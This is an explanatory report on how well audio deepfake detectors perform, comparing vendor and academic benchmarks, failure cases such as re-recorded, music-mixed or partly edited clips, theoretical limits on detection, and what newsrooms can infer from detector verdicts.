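Podonos, a company that sells evaluations of voice AI, began comparing detectors in May 2026. Its test has 4,524 English clips in six file formats. According to Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, half are real speech from three public collections and half are fakes from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos publishes the clips without saying which are real. A developer runs a detector on them and sends the verdicts to Podonos for scoring, so each detector is judged at its own threshold.

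In the first round, two commercial systems passed 95% accuracy. In the second, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* compared 16 systems, and four passed 95%. The table shows the seven commercial systems among the 16. Six of them either made one kind of error (missing fakes or flagging real recordings) far more often than the other, or left the buyer to choose between the two.

| System | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
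|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Whispeak | 97.70% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Aurigin AI | 96.75% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |

The nine open models scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Those trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data did no better than those trained on ASVspoof 2019. Scores were much higher by late October, when Podonos listed 28 systems, 13 of them above 95%. Neural Defend led with 99.93%, or about three mistakes in the whole test. An open model had also passed 95% by then.

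### Why academic and commercial figures disagree

Vendors' own claims are a poor guide. According to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, every vendor advertises about 99%, each on a test set, threshold and choice of fakes it controls. Ahmed (2026) makes the same criticism in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* and adds that a vendor who knows the test data can train on it. Zohaib Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and detection and came first in the round he was writing about. Academic papers can have this problem too. Singh and colleagues work for the detection company UncovAI, and in their study of three recent generators, the free detectors performed unevenly while UncovAI's own product separated real from fake almost perfectly.

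An outside test with hidden answers removes the most obvious of these objections, but the Podonos test has weaknesses of its own:

- Anyone can download the clips. A vendor could label them by ear, or with a strong detector, and train on the result. There is no sign that any vendor has done so.
- Resemble AI makes Chatterbox, one of the generators in the test, and has used Podonos to evaluate it. Its detector was therefore marked partly on its own company's voices, though Chatterbox is only one of about 25 generators.
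- The real speech comes from VCTK, LJSpeech and LibriTTS, which are clean recordings of people reading and which speech researchers have used for years. A detector may well know them already, so the false alarm rates could be lower than they would be on a hidden phone recording.

The open models scored low in Podonos's test, but Podonos ran ready-made, publicly available versions without adjusting them. On DFBench, another leaderboard with hidden answers, several open systems built on wav2vec 2.0 scored between 85% and 91%, and Resemble AI scored 96.7%. DFBench also uses 4,524 files in the same six formats, so it may be using the same audio. Even if the audio differs, research systems can evidently do much better than the old downloadable models that Podonos and the academic studies used.

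The gap that academics report is therefore mostly compatible with the low error rates that companies report. The academic studies tested detectors that nobody had updated, while the company tests covered products that their makers update often. Ahmed says that Resemble AI updates its detection models every week or two. Neither kind of test shows how well a current product would detect voices from a generator released a month later.

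### What separates the good results from the bad

Training data alone makes a very large difference to a detector's error rate. Selvarajan and colleagues quote published results for a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST, tested on SpeechFake, a large collection of fakes from about 40 generation tools. Its EER was 3.54% when trained on SpeechFake's own training clips and 23.78% when trained on ASVspoof 2019. On ML-ITW, training a similar detector on a newer collection, SpoofCeleb, instead of ASVspoof 2019 lowered its EER from 49.40%, roughly equivalent to guessing, to 27.65%.

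How well a detector recognises fakes from unfamiliar generators depends on which fakes it was trained on, not only on how many. ShiftySpeech, a study of vocoders that Selvarajan and colleagues also quote, reported an average EER of 9.14% after training on one vocoder and 32.37% after training on another. *DeepFense*, a 2026 comparison of many combinations of detector and training set, found that training on CodecFake carried over well to other material, while training on a collection from a 2023 competition led to catastrophic failure elsewhere. Developers can't yet tell in advance which fakes will be most useful for training.

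*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes from more than 150 synthesisers and nine kinds of genuine speech, and found that they were also weak on unfamiliar genuine speech. An editor could drop a true story because a detector mistook a real recording for a fake. A test with only one kind of clean read speech can't reveal this weakness.

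Pre-training on large amounts of real speech helps, as the ASVspoof 5 results suggested. *DeepFense* finds that the choice of pre-trained speech model matters most among the factors it compared, and that the classifier on top hardly matters. Consistent with this, the highest-ranked open system in DFBench adds only a simple linear layer to wav2vec 2.0. But pre-training isn't enough by itself. One detector that Sharma and Wang tested used wav2vec 2.0 and was trained on ASVspoof 5, yet its EER was 51.53%.

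Developers can also alter their training clips, for example with noise or compression, so that the detector stops relying on clean sound. Lin and colleagues found this technique, called augmentation, crucial to their results on the harder test sets. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues improved detection accuracy by 57% on a real-world test by training on speech that had passed through realistic channels such as phone calls. They judged this more important than model size.

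Some apparent failures to generalise come from a badly set threshold. In the Podonos test, one open model labelled every clip fake, and three labelled almost every clip real. One of those three flagged 2.5% of the fakes and 0.5% of the real clips, so its scores did separate the two slightly, and a lower threshold might have separated them better. But the EERs in *VoxENES 2026* show that several old detectors would fail at any threshold.

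Even good detectors make more errors when a single threshold has to cover different test sets. The Speech DF Arena (2025) leaderboard reports an average EER, with a separate threshold for each of its 14 test sets, and a pooled EER, with one threshold for all of them. The corrected figures for the company Whispeak's detector were 3.17% average and 8.06% pooled. A newsroom uses one threshold for every recording it receives, so the pooled figure is closer to what it would experience.

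Overlap between training and test material is the hardest factor for outsiders to judge, because it can make a detector seem to generalise when it is only recognising material from its training. Anyone can check the list of training collections for a free detector, but buyers of most commercial detectors have to rely on what the vendor tells them.

### How large the gap is now

The table gives EERs, except in the first row, where the error rate is converted from accuracy. The last column marks tests in which more than the generator changed.

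| Test and detector | Familiar generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| Ciobanu and colleagues: six networks | near 0% | up to about 50%, with new speakers and sources |
| SpeechFake: wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 3.54% | 23.78% |
| EchoFake: wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | 0.27% | 11.86%, with new speakers and replay conditions |
| Sharma and Wang: best of eight public detectors | not tested | 28.98% |
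| ASVspoof 5: best closed entry | not tested | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5: best open entry | not tested | 2.59%, outside data allowed |
| Lin and colleagues: 14 test sets | no separate figure | 1.45%, familiar and new collections mixed |
| Selvarajan and colleagues: four sets of wholly synthetic and real clips | no separate figure | 0.14% to 2.19%, overlap with training unknown |

EchoFake, in the third row, is a set of recent voice clones, some of which the researchers played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Selvarajan and colleagues quote its results for a detector trained on part of the set.

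Older public detectors have error rates of a few per cent or less on material like their training data, but 24% to 50% or more on voices from new generators, so a newsroom that downloads one today might do about as well by guessing.

For the best current systems, the gap in error rate between familiar and unfamiliar generators is probably a few percentage points on clean, wholly synthetic clips. The lowest error rates, around 1%, come from tests in which some of the generators were probably familiar. A more cautious estimate is the 8.61% achieved by the best closed entry in ASVspoof 5, which was trained without outside data, though that result dates from 2024 and the strongest systems have improved since. Error rates on clips from social media are likely to be higher than either figure, and the best available guide is the 11.05% for ML-ITW.

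## How do detectors do on clips that have been compressed, mixed or partly edited?

A newsroom rarely receives a file straight from a generator. Suppose a forger makes the clip of the minister on a laptop, plays it through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, so that it sounds like a secretly recorded conversation. A friend then sends the recording through a messaging app, and a stranger adds background music and posts it.

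The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies poorly, the room adds echoes, and the phone's microphone changes the sound again. Each of these can blur the fine detail where a generator leaves traces. The app then discards detail that listeners would hardly notice, which may include more of those traces. If it uses a neural codec, it also adds traces that look like synthesis. Music covers the speech and fills the pauses, and may itself be AI-generated. Genuine recordings go through the same steps, so the damage can cause false alarms as well as misses. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) makes this point about noise.

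Ordinary compression now harms detection less than mixing or partial editing does, at least for the best products. Selvarajan and colleagues tested their own company's detector on ASVspoof 5 and measured at least 99.69% accuracy under each of 12 conditions, including mobile phone codecs and the Opus format that WhatsApp uses. The hardest condition was MP3 followed by EnCodec, a neural codec. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) also reports a substantial drop in detection after EnCodec, although the speech still sounds good.

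### Suspicious clips from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. The clips were submitted to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a free service for checking suspicious media in 2024, or came from posts flagged by users of the social network X. The service was at first open only to journalists and fact-checkers. People often sent clips they could not judge, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of online speech and closer to what a verification desk sees. Seven people labelled the items and left out those they could not decide on. When the team leader rechecked 342 audio items, the two labels differed for 7.9% of them, but for only 0.6% was one label real and the other fake.

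The researchers cut the audio into four-second pieces and ran three free detectors on them. AASIST, RawNet2 and P3, which uses a pre-trained speech model, had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019. On the new clips their AUCs were 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, an average fall of 48% that left them close to chance. Further training on 60% of the collection raised their AUCs on the rest to between 0.88 and 0.92. The best of eight commercial detectors had an AUC of 0.93 and was 89% accurate. That figure is probably too high, because the labellers had relied partly on commercial detectors for the hardest clips.

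The researchers examined 2,000 of the four-second pieces to find out where the retrained detectors went wrong. Background music lowered accuracy by about 18% and raised the miss rate by about 26%. Background noise lowered accuracy by about 8%, and non-English speech by about 7%. Accuracy was 35% lower on silent pieces.

Newer detectors have closed part of the gap. Ge, Wang and colleagues (*Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, 2025) trained large speech models on 74,000 hours of genuine, synthetic and reprocessed speech. Their best model had an EER of 25.78% on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, compared with 43% to 55% for the three original detectors. It had an EER of 1.31% on the older celebrity fakes in In-the-Wild, so the 2024 clips were still far harder.

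Clip length also matters a great deal. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?*, cut the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* recordings into pieces of different lengths and tested a detector from the same series. Its EER was 27.2% on four-second pieces, 20.4% on 13-second pieces and 14.9% on 50-second pieces. After further training on 29 hours of the collection, the EER fell to 12.2% at four seconds and 9.0% at 50 seconds. An editor who can get the minister's full two minutes should test all of it rather than the eight-second excerpt that is circulating.

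Wang and colleagues also tried finding the five clips most similar to a test clip in a library of labelled recordings and taking the majority label. This cut the EER on four-second pieces to 15.1%, though the gain was limited when the test clips came from sources unlike those in the library. Operators could add new fakes to the library as they appear, without retraining the detector.

### One detector on 31 collections

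Clips from social media differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an error. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) ran one detector on 31 existing collections, using the same threshold throughout, and grouped the results by how the speech had been made or altered. The detector combined XLS-R with AASIST and was trained only on ASVspoof 2019. The median accuracy was 83%, but the range was very wide.

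| Material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 | over 90% |
| Latin American accents (HABLA) | 96% |
| Generators using diffusion or flow matching | 42% to 96%, depending on the collection |
| Several languages, mostly European (MLAAD, ODSS) | 80% and 79% |
| Japanese (SRC4VC) | 26% |
| Celebrity speech collected online (SpoofCeleb) | near chance |
| Genuine speech, played back and re-recorded | 8.7% |
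| Genuine speech rebuilt by a vocoder | 2% and 10% |
| Genuine speech cleaned by AI tools | 18% |

The detector is a research baseline trained on old fakes, so current products should do better on most of these. The low scores on altered genuine speech depend partly on what counts as real. When a vocoder has rebuilt speech from a real recording, Zhu and colleagues count it as real because the speaker and the words are unchanged. Selvarajan and colleagues count it as fake, following the labels of the collections they used, so flagging such a clip is an error in Zhu's test but correct in Selvarajan's.

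### Recordings of recordings

The category name "replayed real" in *AUDDT* implies that the re-recorded clips count as genuine. If so, the detector called about nine in ten of them fake. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, found the opposite error, with re-recorded fakes passing as genuine. They played real and fake clips in six languages through loudspeakers and recorded them again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their best detector had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recordings. It caught every original fake from the generator XTTS v2, but only 59.4% after re-recording. Its accuracy on genuine clips fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%.

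Adding noise to the original files changed the detector's accuracy by at most about three percentage points, so noise alone can't explain the misses. The researchers suspect the misses come from how the room and equipment reshape the sound. When they added simulated room echoes to the training clips, the EER on re-recordings fell to 11.0%. That figure is probably optimistic, because they had measured the echoes in the same set-ups they used for the test.

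The training data may explain why the two studies disagree. Müller and colleagues note that in older collections, including ASVspoof 2019, real and fake clips differ in their noise. A detector can learn to rely on this difference, as other detectors have relied on silence, and then flag any re-recorded clip because it sounds poor. The detector in *AUDDT* was trained on ASVspoof 2019, and the best one in the replay study on a different collection, ODSS. An editor who doesn't know what data a product was trained on can't tell which way it will err.

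Current commercial detectors can also fail on re-recordings. For *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) re-recorded half of their voice clones in a meeting room, a home and an office. Selvarajan and colleagues ran their product on these recordings. It caught 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.62% of the re-recorded ones, and 38.1% of those recorded through the microphone on a pair of wired earbuds. It still labelled 99.37% of re-recorded genuine speech as real. If a clip sounds as if it was played through a loudspeaker, a "real" verdict from this product would therefore be very weak evidence that the voice is genuine, though a "fake" verdict would still be strong evidence of a fake.

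### Background sound

In October, *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) reported tests on mixtures of speech and background sound in which either part could be real or synthetic. Four detectors were trained to call a mixture fake if either part was fake. Two added a simple classifier to a speech model, and two used an audio language model. Their equal error rates (EERs) were 8.3–13.4% when only the background was fake, 21.2–23.7% when only the speech was fake, and 13.9–17.3% when both were.

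Fake speech therefore looked harder to detect than fake background sound, but one generator caused most of the difference. The detectors had not been trained on SoulX-Podcast, which produces podcast-style speech. With a real background, the EER on its speech was between 36.7% and 49.5%, compared with 2.9% to 9.6% on fakes from two collections the detectors had trained on. For those two collections, the EER changed by only a few percentage points when the background was fake too, so a real background did not seem to hide the traces the detectors had learned. The study did not test music, which caused many misses in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

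When the background was also fake, the EER on SoulX-Podcast clips fell to between 16.3% and 20.4%, probably because the detectors were reacting to the background. Such detectors would probably label a real interview as fake if a broadcaster had added AI-made sound effects to it.

Detectors trained only on speech may miss synthetic background sound. In *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*, Das, El Kheir and colleagues (2026) trained a detector built on XLS-R on the ASVspoof 2019 speech dataset. Its equal error rate was 47.6% on AI-made music and 48.8% on AI-made environmental sounds, close to guessing. Buyers should therefore ask vendors whether "fake" means a fake voice or any fake sound in the file.

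Ge and colleagues also removed one band of frequencies at a time. Without the band from 7,200 to 8,000 hertz, the EER of the XLS-R detector on fake backgrounds rose from 9.5% to 26.2%. A traditional phone line carries nothing that high, so a recorded call would not contain this evidence. The same detector relied most on frequencies below 800 hertz to recognise fake speech, and a phone line carries part of that range.

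### A few false words in a genuine recording

A forger who has a real recording of the minister may need to replace only a word or a phrase. Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) built *HQ-MPSD*, a collection of such partial fakes, from audiobooks in eight languages. They cloned each reader's voice, matched the loudness of the cloned words to the original, cut between words and blended each join over 30 milliseconds. They added echo or noise to some clips. They then trained five detectors on the English part. The best had an EER of 0.29% on English, but between 27.5% and 36.1% on the other seven languages. Across all five detectors, EERs outside English ranged from 21.6% to 55.3%.

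Selvarajan and colleagues used two English collections to measure how detection depends on the share of a clip that is fake. In LlamaPartialSpoof, a language model rewrites part of a sentence and a generator speaks the new words in the original voice. In PartialEdit, an editing program replaces a single word. The table gives the percentage of fakes that their product caught.

| Fake share of the clip | LlamaPartialSpoof | PartialEdit |
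|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 99.97% | not tested |
| 50% or more | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| 25% to 50% | 65.2% | 62.6% |
| 10% to 25% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Under 10% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

A word lasting half a second makes up about 0.4% of the minister's two minutes, so a tool that gives the whole file one score would almost certainly miss it. The product raised no false alarms on the 10,573 genuine recordings in LlamaPartialSpoof, so here too only its "real" verdicts are unreliable. It caught every PartialEdit fake when the whole file had passed through the editing program's neural codec, but only about a third when the forger pasted the new word into the original recording, so it was evidently detecting the codec's traces across the file rather than the false word.

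Scoring four-second windows separately would help only a little. A half-second fake fills an eighth of a window, and the product caught only about a quarter of fakes in that range. False alarms also add up across windows. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine windows, with independent errors, will flag at least one of the thirty windows in 26% of genuine two-minute recordings.

Some researchers are trying to locate the false words instead. *Can LLMs Help Localize Fake Words in Partially Fake Speech?* (2026) describes a speech language model trained to do this. Forgers usually change a word to alter the meaning of a sentence, often by reversing it, and the model can use that pattern as a clue. But wording is weak evidence that the audio was edited, because a minister, for example, may really have said "never".

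### Languages with little training data

Most collections of fakes are in English, and results in other languages are uneven. In the ML-ITW collection of social media clips, Selvarajan and colleagues' product caught 97.0% of Spanish fakes, 56.5% of Portuguese ones and 22.7% of Russian ones, though there were only 44 Russian fakes. Language may not be the main cause of these differences. The same product caught all but 17 of 741,594 synthetic clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu from a laboratory collection, but only 79.1% of Hindi fakes on social media. The laboratory collection has no genuine speech, so testing on it doesn't measure how often the product would flag real speakers of those languages.

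False alarms can be concentrated in one language. On the audiobook recordings in *HQ-MPSD*, the product labelled 22.3% of genuine Polish speech as fake, but no more than 4.4% in any of the other seven languages. A Polish newsroom could discover this before relying on the detector by running a few hundred of its own archive recordings through it. The results would also show whether the newsroom's recording equipment or the way it stores files causes false alarms.

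### Genuine speech that software has cleaned or dubbed

Podcasters, broadcasters and phone users often clean up speech with AI tools. Some of these tools generate the voice again from what they can recover of it, instead of only filtering out noise. This probably explains why the detector in *AUDDT* classified 82% of cleaned recordings as fake.

Developers can train a detector to accept recordings cleaned with a particular tool. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) further trained an open detector on real and synthetic speech, including clips in which software had made the voice breathy or creaky. The detector then accepted as real only about 12% of human recordings cleaned with a restoration program called Sidon. After they added Sidon examples to the training data, it accepted 88%. Training on the altered voices had not prepared it for Sidon, so a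 detector may need examples from each kind of tool.

The researchers then had the detector report separately whether the speaker was human and whether software had processed the speech. It identified processed speech almost perfectly but labelled 683 of 2,000 processed human recordings as processed synthetic speech. Some developers deliberately train detectors to treat processed human speech as fake. Ge and colleagues did this with restored human speech in their 2025 work because they wanted the model to detect any trace of processing.

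An editor should submit a clip to a detector exactly as it arrived, because detectors have raised false alarms on cleaned speech. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* reports that cleaning clips with Adobe Podcast Enhance, a commercial tool, improved detection on noisy and MP3-compressed audio, but the editor should still treat a result from a cleaned copy as a second opinion at most.

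A detector can correctly identify a clip as synthetic even when the clip isn't misleading. This happens when a broadcaster openly dubs a minister's interview into another language with a clone of the minister's voice. The dubbed clip is misleading only if someone removes the label or the translation is wrong. The labellers of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* often had trouble telling a dubbed video from one in which AI had altered the lips to fit new words. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, notes that a reading such as "30 percent artificial" doesn't show what changed in an image or whether its meaning changed, and the same is true of sound.

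### Verdicts that deserve little weight

A detector can give a very confident score on a difficult clip and still be wrong. Half of the fakes that Selvarajan and colleagues' product missed in ML-ITW had a fake score of 0.007 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, so a newsroom could not have caught them by lowering the threshold a little. The table lists the kinds of clip on which an editor should discount a detector's verdict, and which verdict to discount.

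| Clip | Verdict to discount |
|---|---|
| Sounds as if someone recorded it from a loudspeaker | "Real", and also "fake" if the detector learned from older collections |
| Has music under the voice | "Real", and also "fake" if the detector reacts to AI-made music |
| Is mostly undisputed, with an argument over a few words | "Real" |
| Lasts only a few seconds | Both |
| Is in a language for which nobody has measured the detector's errors | Both |
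| Has passed through AI noise removal or a neural codec | "Fake" |
| Comes from an openly dubbed programme | "Fake", as evidence of deception |

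## Will generators always outrun detectors?

Developers can train a detector on a generator's output only once that generator exists, so forgers can use a new generator before any detector has been trained on it. New voice generators also appear quickly. For the *AUDETER* collection, Wang and colleagues picked 11 popular text-to-speech systems, of which one dates from 2021, one from 2022, two from 2023, three from 2024 and four from 2025. They favoured recent systems, so the list exaggerates the acceleration. Still, a developer who finished training a detector at the end of 2023 could have used samples from only four of the 11.

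A forger can also pick the generator that a detector is worst at catching, and may need only one success. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and a political group releases 20 different fake clips before an election. If the detector's errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one clip. People can also alter audio to lower a detector's score.

A generator can become harder to detect even when its developers ignore detectors. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to the acoustic model of F5-TTS, a free voice cloner. The acoustic model turns text into a representation from which a vocoder, in this case BigVGAN, makes sound. The training did not use a detector, and speech quality stayed about the same, but existing detectors had a higher equal error rate (EER) on the new output.

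### A limit that applies to every detector

Retraining can help only if real and synthetic speech still differ. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) shows how the size of that difference limits a detector's performance. The paper is about text, but its theorem holds for any two sources of data, including real and synthetic speech.

Total variation distance, T, measures how much real and synthetic speech differ. For any rule that flags clips as fake, the share of real clips it flags can be subtracted from the share of fakes it flags. T is the largest result that any possible rule can achieve. It is 0 if real and synthetic speech are statistically identical and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

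By definition, then, no detector can catch a share of fakes greater than its false alarm rate plus T. On a graph of fakes caught against false alarms, the best conceivable curve starts at a height of T, climbs in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The AUC is the area under the curve, so

AUC ≤ 1/2 + T − T²/2

The same reasoning limits how low the EER can go. The miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − T, so when they are equal, each is at least (1 − T)/2.

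| T | Highest possible AUC | Lowest possible EER | Most fakes caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

At T = 0.2, even a perfectly designed detector would be nearly useless to an editor. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of fakes with 1% false alarms requires a T of at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also requires that T shrink as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an intuitive assumption, but they admit that T is extremely hard to estimate from a limited number of samples. They support the assumption with two experiments on text. In the first, they generated artificial text from known probabilities, so that they could calculate T exactly, and found that larger models imitated the text more closely. In the second, their estimates of T were lower for larger versions of the language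 model GPT-2.

Speech may not follow the same path, because developers of voice generators mainly aim to satisfy listeners, and a detector can measure details that listeners ignore. Published error rates also give a minimum for T, since a detector with an EER of e implies that T is at least 1 − 2e for the recordings in that test. The best closed entry in ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 8.61%, so T is at least 0.83 for that collection. Neural Defend measured an EER of 0.14% on the same collection, which raises the minimum to 0.997. For the social media clips of ML-ITW, an EER of 11.05% gives a minimum of 0.78.

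These figures describe particular collections, and part of each difference may come from accidental features, such as the length of the silences or the quality of the microphones. T can also be smaller for the clips an editor receives, because a phone line or messaging app that processes real and fake speech in the same way can reduce T but can't increase it.

Even so, the theorem doesn't explain most of the detector failures measured so far. For example, the free detectors that failed on the voice converter Seed-VC had not learned to recognize differences from real speech that a commercial product found in almost every clip.

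### Whether a longer recording helps

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the theorem but objected that it had been applied to one sample at a time. Evidence accumulates over several samples, so detection can still be possible when T is small.

Suppose a slightly blurred "s" occurs in 40% of real four-second segments and 60% of a generator's. Hearing it once would be very weak evidence of a fake. But in 100 independent segments, it should occur about 40 times if the recording is real and 60 times if it is fake. A rule that calls the recording fake if the blur occurs 50 or more times would wrongly flag a real recording about 3% of the time and miss a fake about 2% of the time.

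To put this generally, let T_n be the total variation distance for n segments taken together. If the segments are independent, a standard inequality gives

1 − T_n ≤ (1 − T²)^(n/2)

With T = 0.2 and n = 100, the right-hand side is 0.96^50, or 0.13, so T_n is at least 0.87. The best possible detector then has an AUC of at least (1 + T_n)/2, or about 0.93. Chakraborty and colleagues use a somewhat looser inequality in their proof, which gives a T_n of at least 0.73 and a similar conclusion. The table applies the tighter inequality to recordings of different lengths, again with T = 0.2 for each four-second segment.

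| Length | Independent segments | T_n at least | Best possible AUC at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 6 minutes 40 seconds | 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 13 minutes 20 seconds | 200 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The length needed grows roughly with 1/T², so if a better generator halves T, the detector needs about four times as much speech.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on human and machine versions of news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Ready-made text detectors improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, presents both the theorem and the reply. The two are compatible because the theorem sets the limit for a given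 amount of material, and the reply is that more material raises that limit.

The reply is much weaker for a leaked recording, because the segments of one clip share a voice, a generator, a room and a file format, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, where a flaw occurs in every segment of a clip or in none, 100 segments are no more useful than one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that stronger dependence increases the number of samples needed.

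Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues measured an EER of 27.2% on four-second pieces of clips from 2024, and 14.9% on pieces about twelve times as long. If the extra segments had been independent, and the scores of real and fake clips had followed bell curves of equal width, the EER on the longer pieces should have been about 2%. The measured 14.9% is what about three independent segments would give, which roughly indicates how strongly segments of speech depend on each other. Some of the shortfall may come from how the detector combines evidence, so a better one might gain more from the same 50 seconds.

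Leaked clips also tend to be short, and the forger chooses the length. Eight seconds is enough for one damning sentence. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the factors that affect text detectors, suggests joining several posts by the same author when each is too short to judge. A newsroom could do something similar with several clips from one anonymous account if the same generator made them all, but not when the source has only one recording.

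### How quickly a detector recovers

Shin and colleagues then tested whether a detector could catch up with the generator they had altered. They trained it on the altered generator's output for speakers in the VCTK collection and tested it on output for speakers in LibriSpeech. The EER fell from 19.42% to 7.46%. The detector also got better at detecting speech from the original version of F5-TTS, which it had not been trained on. By the arithmetic above, an EER of 7.46% means that T was still at least 0.85 for the LibriSpeech clips. The change to the generator had mostly removed the traces that older detectors relied on, but other traces remained. But the experiment covers only one generator with one vocoder, and an error rate of 7% is still several times that of the best products on familiar fakes.

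Other researchers have studied how few samples a detector needs to adapt to new fakes. *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* (2025) builds on prototypical networks, a method that averages the feature vectors of a few known fakes and a few known real clips, then gives a new clip the label of the nearer average. The researchers changed how the software combines the examples, and their version did significantly better than earlier methods when samples were scarce. With somewhat larger sets, retraining a detector built on a speech model in the ordinary way also worked well.

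In *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes*, Glazer, Chernin and colleagues (2025) combined a large speech network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that works well with few examples. They tested it on recent voice-cloning models and also built a version personalised to a single known speaker, which held up better against new generators and could adapt after one example. A newsroom could prepare such a detector for the people it covers most, such as the minister, because it has hours of their real speech in its archive.

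Retraining a detector on new fakes requires someone to know which samples are fake. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (Thani, Singh and Singh, 2026) reports an attempt to adapt a detector to a new collection using unlabelled clips. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 62.7%, compared with about 95% when the training and test clips came from the same collection. The classifier was simple, and the two collections differed in recording conditions as well as generators, so a stronger system might gain more.

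A detector's developers can download a free generator and make as many labelled fakes as they like. For a private or modified generator, they depend on clips that somebody has already identified as fake. *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* points out that a handful of presumed fakes is often obtainable even when thousands are not. Those few clips help protect the generator's later victims, but not the first newsroom to receive a clip from it.

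Retraining a detector on new fakes can also make it worse at catching fakes from older generators, which forgers can still use. *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this decline. It adds a calculated disturbance to the feature vectors to preserve the patterns of earlier fakes, and it keeps the detector's treatment of real speech consistent between rounds of training.

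In a revised version of *AUDETER*, Wang and colleagues report that some generators leave such obvious traces that a detector trained on all generators at once concentrates on those traces and does worse on other collections. They therefore trained one detector without those generators, then used it as a teacher for a second detector trained on all of them, so that the second kept the more general clues. The revised paper also gives an EER of 1.87% on In-the-Wild for a detector trained on AUDETER, down from 4.17%. It lists the collection's celebrity speech as test material only, which removes the main doubt about whether the voices in that test were new to the detector.

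These experiments measure recovery by number of samples and error rate, so how many days it takes is still a guess. A vendor that updates its models every week or two, as Ahmed says Resemble AI does, might need a few weeks to notice and cover a new free generator. An editor can ask when a vendor last updated its product and which generators that update covered.

### What favours the defender

Developers often reuse a published vocoder or codec in a new generator, which gives an advantage to detectors that recognise the traces of the shared part. The improvement that Shin and colleagues saw on the original F5-TTS is an example of learning that carried over between two versions of one system. It might not carry over to a generator with a different design, and detectors trained on vocoders have done badly on codecs.

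Companies that sell voice generators could give samples to the developers of detectors before release. Resemble AI sells both products, so it can train its detector on a new voice model before any customer has used it. If the largest vendors all shared samples with one another this way, forgers could no longer use those vendors' new models before detectors had been trained on them. Forgers could still use downloadable models, which anyone can modify and whose makers may have no interest in helping.

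A detector can be worthwhile without catching every fake. If detectors reliably caught the output of the easiest tools, a forger would need more skill, more time or a less convenient generator, and some would give up. This would mostly deter hoaxers and small-time operators. An intelligence service could easily do the extra work, and a skilled forger can turn a difficult method into a simple tool for everyone else.

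Time can also help the defender, because a forger can't improve a clip after releasing it. A detector trained next month may expose a fake that passes today. That is useful for correcting the record or for a court case, but not for an editor who has to decide within an hour.

### Farid's doubts about his own tools

PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* profile from June, reported that Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, had begun to fail his own tests of telling real media from fake. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. In July the radio programme Here & Now reported in *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that, in his view, deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created.

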